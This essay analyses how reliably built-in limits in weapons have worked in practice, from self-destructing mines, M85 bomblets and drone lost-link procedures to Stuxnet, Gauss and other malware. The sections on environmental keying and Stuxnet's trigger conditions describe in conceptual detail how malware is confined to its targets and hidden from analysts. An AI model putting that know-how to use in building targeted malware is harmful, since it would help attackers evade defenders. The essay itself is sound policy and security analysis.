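Plain checks are now routine. *Execution Guardrails* (2019, updated May 2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists dozens of programs that use them. The ransomware LockBit 2.0 does not run if the computer's language is one spoken in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. ShrinkLocker exits unless the victim's domain name fits its criteria.

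These two designs behave differently on a machine the designer did not anticipate. LockBit attacks anything outside its list of exceptions, so an omission from the list leads it to attack a machine it should have spared. ShrinkLocker acts only when it finds a match, so its likelier error is to spare the intended victim, for example because the victim has changed its domain name. Requiring a match is much safer for bystanders, provided that few other machines share the feature being matched.

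An analyst who has the program can find either kind of check, learn what it tests for and remove it, so that the payload runs anywhere. Encrypting the payload does not necessarily prevent this, because if the program carries its own key, anyone with a copy also has the key. Fast16 had a stable outer program with encrypted payloads inside, according to Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026), and analysts still recovered the density threshold.

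### Environmental keying

In environmental keying, the designer encrypts the payload but does not store the key in the program. The program can compute the key only from features of the intended target. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) describes several ways to do this.

Their method uses a hash function, H, which turns any piece of text into a number of fixed length. Computing the number from the text is easy, but working back from the number to the text is infeasible except by guessing. Suppose the designer knows the name, N, of a computer inside the target's network. The designer calculates

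K = H(N) and M = H(K)

and encrypts the payload with the key K. The program carries the encrypted payload and M, but neither N nor K. On each network it reaches, it hashes the names it finds there twice and compares the results with M. If one matches, the program has found N, and hashing N once gives the key.

An analyst who examines the program can see M but can't compute K from it. Deleting the comparison does not help, because the payload remains encrypted. Riordan and Schneier give the example of a virus that carries special instructions for one company's network. Someone who captured it elsewhere and did not know which company it was for could not read those instructions.

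An analyst may be able to find the key by guessing N. If N is the name of a computer and the analyst has a list of a billion possible names, a machine that tests a billion names a second will find the key in about a second. Riordan and Schneier propose combining several features to prevent this. If the key needs three names in the right order, a program inside a target network with 1,000 computers has 1,000³, or a billion, combinations to test, which is still quick. An outsider with a billion possible names has 10²⁷ combinations to test, which would take more than 30 billion years at the same speed. But this protection fails if the analyst correctly suspects one organisation and has a list of its computers, because the analyst can then search as quickly as the program can.

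Requiring several features also makes false stops more likely. If the target replaces one of the three computers, the key no longer exists there, and the payload can't open. Riordan and Schneier describe a way to split the key so that only some of the features are needed, such as any three out of five. The payload can then open despite some changes at the target, but the key is easier to guess than if the program needed all five.

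Keying to a date is harder because an analyst can try every day in the next 30 years in about 11,000 guesses, and can set a test computer's clock to any of them. For an expiry date, Riordan and Schneier add a server that holds a secret and supplies the key only before the deadline. After the deadline, a copy that has not obtained the key can never open its payload. The program then needs a connection, and the designer has to trust the server's owner not to help an analyst. The server also can't stop a copy that obtained the key in time and kept it.

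Keying limits where a payload can be decrypted, but not what it does afterwards. The code that spreads the program and searches for the key must also stay unencrypted, because it has to run on machines that are not the target. Anyone who has both the program and the target's environment can decrypt the whole payload, and that may include the victim.

The limit's narrowness depends on which feature of the target the payload checks. MITRE ATT&CK records that the hacking group APT41 derived a key partly from a disk volume's serial number, which ties the payload closely to one machine. LunarLoader, a program in the same catalogue, used the victim's domain name, which an entire organisation may share. MITRE advises defenders not to try to block this technique, called environmental keying, because it may protect computers that the attacker did not mean to hit.

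### Gauss, a payload that stayed locked

Gauss is the best-known real-world case. This spyware came to light in 2012, mostly on computers in Lebanon, and collected passwords and data from customers of several Lebanese banks, according to SecurityWeek. It also placed files containing an encrypted payload on USB sticks.

Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how the lock works. On each computer, the program lists the folders that Windows searches for software. It adds the names of any Program Files folders that begin with a special symbol such as "~" or a character from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. It then combines each possible pair of entries with a fixed string of random data, hashes the result about 10,000 times and compares it with a stored value. If a pair matches, the program repeats the hashing with that pair and different random data to make the key.

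The Russian security firm tried millions of combinations without success. In August 2012 it published samples of the encrypted data and asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help. Softpedia's *Hashcat Releases Tool for Cracking Encrypted Payload of the Gauss Malware* reported that Jens Steube, who created the password-cracking tool Hashcat, released a program for the task. As of December 2026, there is no public report of anyone decrypting the payload.

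The main obstacle is probably that nobody outside the target has the right folder names on their list, rather than a lack of computing power. If analysts had 100,000 candidates for each half of the pair, they would have 10 billion pairs to test. At 10,000 hashes per pair, that is 10¹⁴ hashes. A modern graphics card can do roughly 100 billion hashes of this type a second, so it would finish in under 20 minutes.

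Even cracking the encryption might not identify the target. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky said that cracking the key would reveal the payload but not directly the system configuration that unlocks it. That is true if someone finds the key itself, because the folder names can't be worked out from a hash. Someone who found the key by guessing the folder names would at least know those names.

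Gauss is strong evidence that keying can keep a payload unreadable for years, even when specialists have the whole program, but much weaker evidence of precise targeting. There is no confirmed case of the payload being decrypted on any computer, so nobody outside the operation knows whether it reached its target, what it did or whether other computers had the same pair of folders. The keying also did not protect the bank customers whose data the rest of Gauss collected.

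### Precision depends on intelligence

An attacker can use a cyber weapon discriminately only if it can be directed at explicitly designated targets and, when used against them, causes as little significant harm to others as possible. Target fingerprints and keying help mainly with the first condition. The second depends on what else relies on the target, which the payload often can't observe.

Suppose an attacker wants to disable a foreign ministry's mail server and keys the payload to that server's serial number. The payload activates on the right machine, but if the health ministry uses the same server, its staff lose their email too.

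A payload that quietly corrupts a machine's results can do more harm to other systems than one that destroys the machine. A connected system may switch to a backup if a server stops responding, but accept false data from one that still responds. The payload's designer therefore needs to know who uses the results.

An attacker usually needs more intelligence to confine a cyber payload to its target than to carry out an air strike of comparable precision. Serial numbers and network layouts may come from a spy or an earlier intrusion, and they go out of date when the target replaces equipment. The weapon can collect some information itself, for example by measuring whether neighbouring computers are slowing down. But it can't monitor a connection that it hasn't detected and its designer didn't know about. Raymond and colleagues accept that control over malware is only as good as the intelligence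 behind it, and advise against using such weapons without enough intelligence.

States could make part of the task easier by putting a machine-readable tag on hospital systems, as a red cross marks a hospital building. A payload could check for the tag before acting. But an army could put the same tag on its own servers, and searching for the tag might alert the target to the intrusion. The designer would also have to decide in advance what the payload should do on a machine that matches the target fingerprint and carries a hospital tag.

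## How reliably have limits in physical weapons worked in the field?

The Technical Annex of *Amended Protocol II* (1996) limits the failure rate of self-destructing anti-personnel mines that are scattered by aircraft or artillery, or laid by hand outside a guarded area. The mines must be designed so that at most 10% of those activated fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up self-deactivation feature, at most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

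If a force scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and all of those may still be live. After 120 days, up to 10 may still work, and the other 990 should be inert.

If self-destruction fails in 10% of 10,000 mines, the most the rule allows, the back-up may fail in only 10 of those 1,000 mines, or 1%. This calculation (10% × 1% = 0.1%) treats the two mechanisms as independent. If a single defect disabled both mechanisms in 0.2% of the 10,000 mines, 20 would still work after 120 days, twice the limit, even if neither mechanism failed for any other reason.

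To be 95% confident that a mine meets the limit of one survivor in 1,000, a tester would have to lay about 3,000 mines, wait 120 days and find none still working. The annex regulates how makers design and build the mine, but it does not prescribe a trial or set a procedure for counting failures in the field. Both of its percentages cover only activated mines, so they exclude mines that land without arming. Anti-vehicle mines have no numerical limit.

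States could postpone compliance for older mines until nine years after the protocol took effect. In the meantime, scattered anti-personnel mines needed to meet only one of the two requirements. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

### American mines in the 1991 Gulf War

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in mixed loads of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. Their timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and their batteries were supposed to run down within 120 days in case the timer failed.

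The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction in its mines at 99.99%. At that rate, about 12 mines should have failed to destroy themselves in the whole Gulf War. But Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, compares the two figures.

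The Department of Defense replied that the company's data were unreliable and that the company had misidentified ordnance. The department's best evidence concerned RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine. The company reported 746 RAAM duds (munitions that had not exploded as intended), but American forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines. GAO could not resolve the discrepancy.

The 99.99% figure is still too high after allowing for this objection. Leaving out every artillery mine leaves 1,046 Gators, which is about 0.9% of the 116,770 that aircraft dropped and roughly 90 times the number expected at the Pentagon's rate. The true failure rate was probably higher, because this calculation assumes that every Gator fell in the one sector, when some fell in Iraq.

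Some Pentagon experts suggested that American forces had used many thousands more mines than they recorded, and Army records were certainly incomplete. But unrecorded mines can't explain the 1,046 Gators left behind if only one in 10,000 failed. At that rate, American forces would have had to use more than 10 million Gators, and they took only 2.2 million mines of all types to the region.

There are also reasons to trust the company's count. Kuwait paid the company by the area it cleared, so reporting more mines did not earn it more. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines visited the operation and judged its recording thorough and accurate. A later Pentagon study used the same figures to estimate clearance costs.

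The count does not show how many of these mines were still live, because a Gator with a flat battery counts as a failure to self-destruct even if it can no longer function as a mine. Former employees told GAO that they treated the mines as hazardous and that, more than a year after the war, they saw what they thought were Gators exploding with no apparent trigger. They guessed that desert heat had set the mines off, which would mean the explosive could still detonate after the battery went flat.

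Amended Protocol II allows up to 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct, so a failure rate of 0.9% would be well within its limit. The Gator may have met that part of the standard while falling far short of the Pentagon's claim.

Published failure rates for self-destructing mines differ partly because they count different things. The Pentagon's mine office reported that tests of almost 67,000 of these mines at a proving ground left no live ones, which is good evidence for a live-mine rate below 0.01% under those conditions. But an Army field manual from 1998 put the share that fail to self-destruct as intended at 2 to 5%, and an Army study from 2000 gave dud rates of over 7% and over 10% for two versions of RAAM. In a test of Volcano, another system for scattering mines, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but GAO mentions only one dud that could still explode. The failure rate in that test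 was therefore about 12% if every kind of failure counts, or about 0.2% if only duds that could still explode count.

Even a working timer protects troops only if they know where the mines are and when the timer started. According to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later found themselves in the minefields. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, but they could not identify the type of mine or unexploded munition that caused 142 casualties. The Pentagon objected to any suggestion that American mines had caused some of those casualties.

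Bomb disposal teams plan for late explosions. Their procedure for Gator mines is to wait 22 days before starting work, about one and a half times the longest timer setting.

### M85 bomblets in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet, a small explosive charge that an artillery shell scatters over a target. One type of shell holds 49. The bomblet should explode on impact, and if it does not, a self-destruct device should set it off a few seconds later.

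Makers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s failed. British commanders who used them in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A military bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8% of the M85s in each shell, but nobody had kept systematic records.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007) made a proper count of the duds left by Israel's use of M85 bomblets in Lebanon in 2006. They published it in *M85* with Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian mine-clearance organisation. Israel had not released data on where it fired the shells or how many it used, so the researchers worked out the number at each site from empty casings and from the separate base sections that fall away when a shell opens. They multiplied this by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Clearance teams searched the surface and the soil beneath it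 for duds, and the researchers added duds that others had already removed if they could establish where those had lain. Israel had also fired a nearly identical bomblet without self-destruction, so the researchers photographed the duds to tell the types apart.

The team had enough evidence for a firm figure at three sites:

| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
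| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, that is 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets. A failure rate of 1% would have produced about four.

These figures include only shells that opened normally. At Bafliyah, three more shells opened very low or hit the ground unopened, and left another 43 duds. Counting those duds would raise the site's overall failure rate to 25%. They are also a danger to farmers, but they are weak evidence of how reliable the bomblet itself is.

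Eight shells are too few to establish an average for the war. The choice of sites also biases the result upwards, because people who had found unexploded bomblets supplied the strike locations, so a strike that left none would not have been listed. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group, a clearance organisation, estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3%, but expected to find more in a fuller search. Inter Press Service reported that independent studies put the M85's failure rate under real conditions at 5 to 10%, and that Chris Clark, who managed the UN's clearance programme in southern Lebanon, agreed. All of these estimates are above the makers' figure.

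The M85 still failed less often than older American bomblets without self-destruction. The UN clearance centre thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all the bomblets fired into southern Lebanon, most of which were the older types. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from self-destruction, because the M85 was also newer and better made.

### A backup that shares parts with the main fuze

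The M85's backup often failed along with the main fuze because both depend on the same small slide. The bomblet is spinning rapidly when it leaves its shell. A ribbon unfurls and unscrews the striker, and the spin then throws the slide outwards until it locks into the armed position. The slide's movement also lights a slow-burning delay, which should set off the bomblet 15 seconds later if the impact has not already done so.

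If the slide jams, neither the impact fuze nor the delay can work. King and colleagues list at least 20 things that can go wrong before either is ready. For example, stacked bomblets can scrape against each other as they leave the shell, which pinches the slot that holds the slide. The two systems also share a detonator, so neither works if it is faulty.

About half the M85 duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon had not fully armed, so their self-destruct devices could not work. The rest had armed, but both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had then failed. The calculation behind Amended Protocol II's mine standard assumes that the backup fails independently of the main system. The M85's self-destruct delay is independent only of the impact, so it can still work when, for example, mud cushions the landing.

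Movement can restart the arming sequence in an unarmed dud, though makers sometimes describe these duds as non-hazardous because the sequence stopped before the dud could explode. Researchers tested this by putting unarmed duds from Norwegian trials into a concrete mixer, a severe imitation of rough handling and transport. According to Norwegian People's Aid, 19.4% of the M85s exploded.

Self-destruct mechanisms can also make clearance harder. An M85 dud has two systems that might set it off. Bomb disposal staff can often make simpler armed bomblets safe by pushing the slide back, but they cannot do this with an armed M85.

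### Why tests gave better results

In 2006, Norway fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel, and only 104 (1.11%) failed. Hard ground is ideal for an impact fuze, so the self-destruct device, which is the built-in limit, came into play in just 35 bomblets. It worked in 26 of them (74%). Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38%. The trial therefore provides only a very small sample for judging the limit's reliability.

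Soft ground would change the result. Suppose 10% of armed bomblets fail to explode on landing in mud, and self-destruction again works 74% of the time. Out of 10,000 bomblets, about 100 would never arm, as in the Norwegian trial. About 990 of the rest would fail on impact, and about 730 of those would self-destruct. That would leave about 360 duds, or 3.6%, compared with about 1,090 without self-destruction. Self-destruction would prevent far more duds than it did on gravel, but the failure rate would still be more than three times the one Norway measured.

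US Army manuals warn that scattered self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. In Kuwait, blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface.

The force of firing is a better explanation for the M85's poor results in Lebanon than the terrain, the crews or the ammunition's age. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more stress on the bomblets. In the Norwegian trial, the failure rate rose to 1.47% at the highest charge the guns could use, and guns with longer barrels, including some of Israel's, can use an even larger charge. The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard and stony, the crews were professional soldiers who were not under enemy artillery fire, and King and colleagues thought the ammunition, made in 1990, was too new for age to matter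 much.

Older stock is less reliable because the slow-burning delay tends to deteriorate faster than other parts. Crews under pressure also make mistakes that a careful test avoids, such as setting a shell's fuze so that the shell opens too low for the bomblets to arm.

Tests can also be harsher than combat. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) notes that one batch of American rockets had a 23% dud rate after testers cooled them to −25°F. The Army had not retested them at Gulf War temperatures, so the figure may have overstated their failure rate in the war.

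Some governments responded to the M85 findings by saying their own stocks were different. Switzerland, for example, said it had modified its version. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most of the causes of failure they had found. Their argument is strong for failures caused by damage during firing and ejection, but only a count of how many modified M85s failed in use could show how much the changes helped.

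### The cluster munition exemption and the CBU-105

The M85 study informed the 2008 negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter bomblets. Several governments had wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct device, and the negotiators refused. Article 2 instead exempts a weapon only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, the general term for bomblets and other small munitions that a larger one releases.
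- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Capping the number of submunitions in a weapon limits the harm even when the electronics fail. If one in ten fails, a weapon with nine leaves about one dud, a shell with 49 M85s leaves about five, and a full load of 12 American rockets, each with 644 bomblets, leaves more than 770.

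The American CBU-105 has the required electronics, but its 40 submunitions exceed the convention's cap, so it falls under the ban. Each bomb releases ten canisters, and each canister releases four submunitions called skeets, according to Human Wrongs Watch's *Yemen* (2015), which reproduces a Human Rights Watch report. A skeet senses a target such as an armoured vehicle and explodes above it. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia, which used the bomb in Yemen, has joined the convention.

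Textron, the maker of the CBU-105, advertised two redundant self-destruct modes and a timed self-deactivation mode, "leaving a clean battlefield", according to Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians*. In 2011, the agency that handles American arms sales described the CBU-105 as the only cluster munition whose submunitions met the US export limit of 1% duds.

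Human Rights Watch then found canisters on the ground in Yemen with skeets still attached. Eurasia Review's *Yemen*, which carries the organisation's 2016 findings, lists at least three attacks where this happened, in Saada and Sanaa in 2015 and in Amran in 2016. Human Rights Watch concluded that the skeets had either failed to leave their canisters or had left them but failed to explode.

Photographs of skeets still in their canisters show that the weapon malfunctioned and that these skeets did not self-destruct. A failure rate can't be calculated from the photographs, because nobody outside the Saudi-led coalition knows how many CBU-105s it dropped. The self-deactivation feature may have worked, since a photograph can't show whether the battery had run out. One plausible explanation for the failure to self-destruct is that a skeet has to leave its canister before its self-destruct sequence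 can begin. If so, a release failure would keep both the skeet and its self-destruct feature from working, as a jammed slide does in the M85.

A tester would have to try about 300 skeets without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. King and colleagues considered live-fire tests on a statistically useful scale too expensive for advanced weapons of this kind.

### Ukraine and the renewed debate

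American cluster shells sent to Ukraine contain older M42 and M46 bomblets that lack self-destruct mechanisms, so they provide no evidence of how reliably such mechanisms work. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid estimates from its clearance work that at least 20% of these bomblets fail, which gives a rough baseline for bomblets without self-destruct mechanisms.

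In November 2024 the United States also agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines that become inert when their batteries run out. Both countries are parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limit of one working mine in 1,000 after 120 days applies to the design of these mines. Checking how they perform is difficult while fighting continues, because it would require a full search of each site and a reliable estimate of how many mines landed there, as in the count King and colleagues made in Lebanon.

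When Lithuania gave notice in 2024 that it would withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, it argued that newer weapons had better safety and self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanies the re-released M85 study, rejects this argument. It acknowledges that Russia and others have developed new self-destruct mechanisms since 2008, but maintains that no new cluster munition meaningfully changes the study's conclusions.

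The notice gives no failure counts for the new Russian types, so they could be more or less reliable than the M85. Its argument about scale does not depend on those counts, because even a 1% failure rate among the bomblets fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

### Drones that lost contact

Lost-link procedures usually work without attracting attention. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes lost contact as routine. Most drones circle until their operators reconnect, which usually happens quickly.

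Accident records mainly cover failures. A Washington Post investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), found that more than 400 large American military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001, from causes including mechanical breakdowns, human error and bad weather. Defence officials replied that they were confident in their drones and that most of the crashes happened under harsh wartime conditions, according to AVweb's *400 Military Drone Crashes Since 2001*. This total can't be used to calculate a failure rate for lost-link procedures, because it includes crashes from all causes and leaves out the times a procedure brought a drone home.

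In August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8 Fire Scout helicopter drone about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). The procedure that should have returned it to base did not start, and the drone flew northwest into restricted airspace near Washington. Its operators moved to another ground station, regained control and landed it.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link procedure. The helicopter abandoned the procedure and continued on its course, even though contact had not been properly restored. A brief contact was apparently enough to cancel the limit, and nothing restarted it. The Navy restricted flights and changed the software. It also pointed out that the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, though that is a short record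 for judging a fault that occurs only when a message arrives at a particular moment.

A more serious failure occurred over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009, when controllers lost contact with an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing leaked Pentagon documents, reports that the Reaper was heading towards Tajikistan when an F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. Its controller regained contact at the last minute and steered it into remote ground. The Air Force reported no civilian injuries or property damage, an outcome that depended on a fighter reaching the drone in time.

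In March 2022 a Tu-141, a Soviet-designed reconnaissance drone, crashed in Zagreb, far from the fighting in Ukraine. Its crew programs its route before launch, so it can go astray even without a communications failure. Its fuel limits how far it can stray, but its range of roughly 1,000 km is enough to cross several borders. An enemy can also divert a drone by jamming or spoofing its navigation.

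A single fault can disable both a drone and its lost-link procedure. In June 2015 a fuel leak caught fire in the engine compartment of an MQ-1B Predator. A U.S. Air Force investigation found that the fire damaged the electrical system, data link and flight controls before the engine failed completely. The Predator could no longer fly the route intended for when it lost its link.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether the lost-link procedure ran. A Predator that lost contact in May 2009 did not return to its base, and searchers never found it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another disappeared after losing its link in 2017. The U.S. Air Force reported that radar controllers and a fighter in the area did not detect it with certainty near its emergency route, and that investigators had no wreckage to examine.

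The procedure also depends on what the crew has programmed the drone to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an MQ-9 that crashed into the sea in September 2023. An inexperienced pilot made errors, and an overbearing supervisor made them worse. Investigators concluded that the crew could have saved the aircraft by setting its emergency mission to bring it back.

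## How well did the limits in known cyber attacks hold?

In the documented cases, programmers restricted what a payload damaged more successfully than where the program spread. Copies of a computer worm can't be found by a physical search, as unexploded bomblets were in Lebanon, so the evidence comes mainly from analysts who take apart recovered copies and from victims' reports.

### The Morris worm

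Robert Tappan Morris's worm of November 1988 had no destructive payload, so it could do harm only by spreading. It could run only on VAX and Sun-3 computers with certain versions of Unix, and this limit held. Morris may not have chosen the limit out of restraint. He had pointed out a flaw in the Sun-4 system to staff at Carnegie Mellon University a year earlier, and Raymond and colleagues suggest that he may have spared that system to draw attention away from himself.

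The check for an existing copy was much less effective, because the worm ignored the result one time in seven. Suppose other infected machines try to infect a computer 70 times in one night. With a strict check, the computer would still have one copy in the morning, but with Morris's exception it would have about ten more. Each extra copy also tries to infect other machines, so the number of attempts keeps growing. Nothing else protected the network from overload, so this small exception was enough to cause it.

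### What Stuxnet checked before it did damage

Stuxnet, which came to light in June 2010, infected Windows computers in order to reach the industrial controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Symantec, an American security company, published the most detailed account of its code in a dossier that it last revised in February 2011. Before Stuxnet sabotaged anything, several conditions had to hold:

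1. The infected computer had to run Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers.
2. The controller had to be a particular Siemens model, the S7-315-2.
3. The controller had to use a certain communications module and at least 33 motor drives from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer.
4. The drives had to report running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz, for long enough to fill a counter. This took about 13 days at the fastest rate.

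The last condition checks how the equipment is running as well as what type it is. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives the centrifuges' normal speed as 63,000 revolutions per minute, or 1,050 per second, which falls inside the range. A factory that used the same drives to run slower motors would have passed the hardware check but escaped the sabotage.

Stuxnet also limited how much damage it did at once. It raised the centrifuges' speed by a third for 15 minutes, then left them alone for about 27 days. Next it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which took 50 minutes. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, argues that the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out rather than destroy them all at once. They did not disable the system that isolates failing centrifuges, although they had code that could have done so. Mass destruction might have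 revealed the cause, and it would have added little delay because Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in mid-2010, more than it was operating.

This restraint helped keep the attack secret, but it did not extend to every safety feature. Symantec found that Stuxnet suspended a controller routine that runs every tenth of a second and may have handled emergency shutdowns. Operators who noticed something wrong might then have been unable to stop the equipment safely.

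The damage at Natanz remains uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain, and treats Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner also cautions that something else could have caused the plant's problems in 2009.

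There is no confirmed case of Stuxnet damaging equipment anywhere else, but one part of its code came closer than its reputation for precision suggests. The versions that spread widely also carried an unfinished attack on a larger controller, the S7-417. This attack needed a block of data, which an earlier version of Stuxnet had built after examining the plant's layout. In the later versions, the function for building the block was incomplete, but Stuxnet still copied the attack onto an S7-417 whenever an engineer used an infected computer to update the controller.

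The copied attack program was unfinished and could not run without the data block. But if the controller already had an unrelated block with the same number, 8061, Stuxnet could overwrite three bytes of it and perhaps disrupt the plant. Symantec describes this as a possibility and reports no actual case.

### How Stuxnet spread

Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by 29 September 2010. About 60% were in Iran, which leaves roughly 40,000 elsewhere. The count includes only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, so it leaves out machines on isolated networks, the attackers' main targets.

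Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the records in 3,280 recovered samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The infections involved 1,800 different network domains, so Stuxnet had spread to many organisations beyond the networks where it started.

The attackers made it spread more aggressively over time. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, describe a version that someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. It spread only through Step 7 project files, so a computer that never opened such a file was safe. Later versions had many more routes:

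| Version | Programmers compiled it | Stops infecting | Main ways of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Before November 2007 | 4 July 2009 | Step 7 project files, including those on USB sticks |
| 1.001 | 22 June 2009 | 24 June 2012 | Project files, USB sticks, shared network folders, database servers and two Windows flaws |
| 1.100 | 1 March 2010 | 24 June 2012 | As above, but opening the USB stick's folder was enough to cause infection |
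| 1.101 | 14 April 2010 | 24 June 2012 | As above, with a later cut-off for one of the limits on USB spread |

Langner suggests that the attackers had lost their means of infecting authorised engineers' computers directly, so the worm had to get in by spreading on its own. Of the infections Symantec traced, it attributes 69% to the March 2010 version, but it warns that the samples may not be representative. The almost identical April version accounted for far fewer infections.

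The dates in the table also show that an expiry date is a poor guide to how long an operation will last. The attackers compiled version 1.001 only 12 days before version 0.5 was due to stop infecting computers, and gave the new version three more years.

Stuxnet had a stop date of 24 June 2012, but the date may only have stopped it from spreading. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Stuxnet*, an October 2010 essay (Schneier on Security), that the worm would delete itself on that day. Symantec's analysis shows only that Stuxnet would not install itself on new computers or copy itself to USB sticks after the date. Langner found nothing in the worm that could switch off the malicious code on a controller it had already infected, which suggests that sabotage could have continued after the date.

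It is also hard to tell whether the date check made any difference. By 2012, Microsoft had patched the flaws and antivirus programs had been removing Stuxnet for almost two years. A fall in infections would therefore be poor evidence that the limit worked.

### Did the USB limits fail?

Raymond and colleagues write that Stuxnet was supposed to delete itself from a USB stick after three infections, and to delete itself after 21 days, but neither control worked. They cite an essay by Schneier, who makes the claim in one sentence and gives no evidence for it. He wondered whether the programmers had made a mistake or left a feature switched off.

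Symantec's dossier, which is four months newer and based on close study of the code, describes both controls as working, although the 21-day control does something different from what Schneier expected. Stuxnet removes its files from a USB stick once the stick has infected three computers. Once an infection is 21 days old, Stuxnet stops copying itself to more sticks but stays on the computer. Someone who expected it to disappear after 21 days would have found it still running and could easily have concluded that the limit was broken.

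There is little field evidence on whether Stuxnet's limit of three infections per USB stick worked. In May 2010, one infected stick started infections on three computers at the same organisation. That is the most the limit allows, but the result would be the same without a limit if someone used the stick only three times. A configuration setting controls whether Stuxnet removes itself from sticks, so some copies may have behaved differently from the ones Symantec describes.

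Symantec's account is the stronger of the two. It also explains how the worm could spread so far while both controls worked, because they applied to each stick or infection separately, much like Melissa's cap of 50 recipients. If each infected computer passed Stuxnet to two sticks within 21 days, and each stick infected three more computers, the sixth round would add more than 46,000 computers after about four months. Stuxnet could also spread through local networks, where neither control applied.

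Langner shows that an infected controller at Natanz could not have passed the Stuxnet worm to an engineer's laptop, because the controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that infects computers. This rules out a popular explanation for Stuxnet's escape, which blames a software bug and holds that a laptop caught the worm from a controller and released it on the internet.

Langner thinks contractors carried Stuxnet out of Natanz. It spread between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB sticks, not by trying random internet addresses. This restriction was looser than it looks, because contractors who worked at Natanz also connected their laptops at other clients, such as cement plants. Those clients had other contractors, some of whom used remote connections that joined "local" networks on different continents.

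Stuxnet sent the attackers the names and addresses of infected computers, along with basic details of their configuration. Langner infers that the attackers expected the worm to spread beyond the plant, accepted this, and hoped to learn about the contractors' other clients. If so, the limits on spread were never meant to keep it inside Natanz. They still failed to protect bystanders, since each infected organisation had to clean its computers.

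The attackers behind Stuxnet could do little to redirect it. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked Stuxnet's connection to the attackers' servers, and from then on it ran entirely on its own.

### Shamoon and NotPetya: wipers inside company networks

On 15 August 2012, a self-copying program called Shamoon began erasing disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco, apparently after an insider had installed it. A timer started the damage at 11:08 in the morning. Shamoon spread through shared network drives but stayed within the company. It did not affect the machinery that produced oil, which was on a separate network. Aramco's network layout did as much to contain Shamoon as anything in the program.

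NotPetya relied on a similar boundary in June 2017, and it did not hold. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid the malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. This entry point was NotPetya's only real geographic limit, because the payload made Windows computers unusable without first checking their language, time zone or network address.

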